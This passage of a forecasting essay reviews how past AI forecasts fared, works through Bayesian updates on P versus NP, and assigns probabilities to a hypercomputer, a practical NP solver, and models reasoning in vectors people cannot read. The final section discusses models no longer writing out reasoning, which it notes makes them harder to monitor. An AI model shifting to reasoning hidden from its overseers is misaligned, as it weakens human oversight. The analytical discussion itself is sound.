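The seven-in-eleven figure counts only beliefs that have been settled, so it isn't the chance that any given hypothesis is false. P ≠ NP, the Satisfiability Hypothesis and the hardness of unstructured lattices had not been refuted as of early December. It has become risky to assume that the best known running time can't be improved, but it is much less risky to assume that an improvement won't matter in practice, since none of the seven failures has had a known practical effect so far.

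### Which way past forecasts were wrong

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when company heads said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

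| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
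| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner guest suggesting that AI would need several more years to prove that hypothesis, the night before the news that Claude had done it.

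Some forecasts were accurate rather than too low. Epoch AI reviewed a survey about progress during 2025 and found that the median forecasts were close on most tests. Forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right that AI would have little visible effect on economic growth and employment by now.

The annual State of AI Report gives a rougher guide to how often dated predictions come true. It graded 69 of its own predictions, made between 2018 and 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

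These records are a reason to expect earlier dates for things that AI could plausibly do. They are little help in judging forecasts that contradict a theorem or need new physics, since none of the surprises involved either.

### How Aaronson changed his mind about P and NP

Bill Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled computer scientists about P and NP several times. In 2002, 61% thought the classes were different, and by 2019, 88% did. Aaronson was more confident, at 97%. He lowered his estimate to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, then raised it to 96% when they proved VP ≠ VNP in November.

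A short calculation shows whether two points was a reasonable drop. If P equalled NP, 3-SAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm and ETH would be false. So ETH can be true only if P and NP differ. Suppose someone gives ETH a probability of h and P ≠ NP a probability of p. On learning only that ETH is false, they should change their probability for P ≠ NP to

(p − h) / (1 − h).

With p at 97%, the result depends heavily on how much they had trusted ETH.

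| Earlier confidence in ETH | New confidence in P ≠ NP |
|---|---|
| 40% | 95% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 70% |

Aaronson's change fits someone who had given ETH about a 40% chance. A theorist who had been 90% sure of ETH had much more reason to reconsider. The formula leaves out that the new algorithms are only barely faster than exponential. This favours P ≠ NP, because the AI systems might have found something better if 3-SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm.

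VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP, so it could only be supporting evidence. Aaronson raised his probability that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, which means he treated that evidence as about 1.3 times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP.

The day after giving these figures, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". That is a forecast of when someone will find a proof, whereas his 96% is about what is true.

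### Forecast: AI builds a hypercomputer

If the AI can build any device, the limit that applies is the modest physical thesis, which is a conjecture about physics.

A workable test of the forecast would require both correct answers and an accepted physical theory, because answers alone can't settle it. For instance, by the end of 2036, two independent laboratories would have to build the device and use it to determine whether 100 six-state Busy Beaver machines that nobody can decide today ever halt. Later proofs would have to confirm every answer, and physicists would have to accept a theory under which the device works for every program.

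A probability well below 1% is reasonable for a hypercomputer being built in the next ten years, since physical obstacles seem to rule out every known design. One common rule for events that have never happened gives a less reasonable estimate of about 10%. After n years without the event, the rule gives m/(n + m + 1) as the chance of at least one in the next m years, which is 10/101 for the next ten years after ninety without a hypercomputer. The rule uses only the number of years, so it would give the same answer for any machine that people had failed to build since 1936, including a perpetual motion machine.

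A prediction market would probably not give a better estimate. Suppose a contract pays $1 if someone builds a hypercomputer by 2036, and its price is 3 cents. A sceptic who bets against it must tie up 97 cents for ten years to earn 3 cents, which is less than a savings account would pay. The price could therefore stay at a few cents even if hardly anyone expected a hypercomputer by then.

### Forecast: AI finds a practical fast algorithm for NP-complete problems

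A polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems would give ordinary computers a new class of efficiency, but no such algorithm can exist if the hypothesis that P ≠ NP is true. A forecast of a "practical" algorithm needs to define the word, because existing programs already solve some formulas with millions of variables. One possible test is whether, by the end of 2030, a single program correctly decides every formula in a public collection of 3-SAT formulas, each with 10,000 variables, in less than a day per formula on one computer. The collection would include formulas that encode ciphers and formulas that defeat basic solvers, such as those based on the pigeonhole principle.

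The best known guaranteed methods take about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 10¹¹⁷³ for 10,000 variables, so no ordinary improvement in hardware would be enough.

Aaronson's figures imply a 4% chance that P equals NP. Even if it does, the fastest algorithm might be too slow to use. Suppose the algorithm has a one in five chance of being fast enough for the test, and an AI system has a one in four chance of finding it by 2030. The chance that the forecast comes true is then 4% × 1/5 × 1/4, or 0.2%. Both fractions are guesses, but even if both were 1, the chance would be only 4%.

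An AI system could also pass the test even if P ≠ NP. An algorithm that took 1.003ⁿ steps would still be exponential, but at a billion steps a second it would finish a formula with 10,000 variables in about three hours. The base for the best known algorithms fell from 1.618 in 1985 to 1.334 in 1999 and about 1.31 in 2011, and has barely changed since. The AI algorithms of October 2026 don't help at this size. Allowing for both possibilities, a probability of about 1% seems reasonable.

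A weaker forecast is much more likely to come true. AI will probably write better solvers for the formulas engineers use, since no known limit prevents it and a program can easily score every attempt.

### Forecast: AI adopts reasoning that people can't read

This forecast is about internal representations, and no theorem or hypothesis rules it out. In a weak sense it has already come true, because every transformer computes with vectors within each forward pass. AI 2027 makes the stronger prediction that models will reason at length without writing their reasoning down.

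The forecast should specify a number of sequential steps, because a model can use loops without being much deeper than older ones, as GPT-6 Astra shows. A fair test would be whether, by 30 April 2027, a leading company confirms that one of its models does at least ten times as many sequential steps between written tokens as GPT-4 does. If OpenAI's account of Astra's depth is right, Astra falls well short of that threshold.

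To show that people can't read the reasoning, researchers would also need full access to the vectors. They could try to describe the model's intermediate results in words and check the descriptions by changing the vectors, as they have done with small networks. If they succeeded, people could read the reasoning even though the model hadn't written it out.

Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. AI 2027 made its prediction for April 2027 24 months in advance, so at that pace it would come true between about July 2027 and February 2028. Companies also have a reason to delay giving up written reasoning, since it makes models easier to monitor. A fair estimate is perhaps a one-in-six chance by April 2027 and a somewhat better than even chance by the end of 2028.
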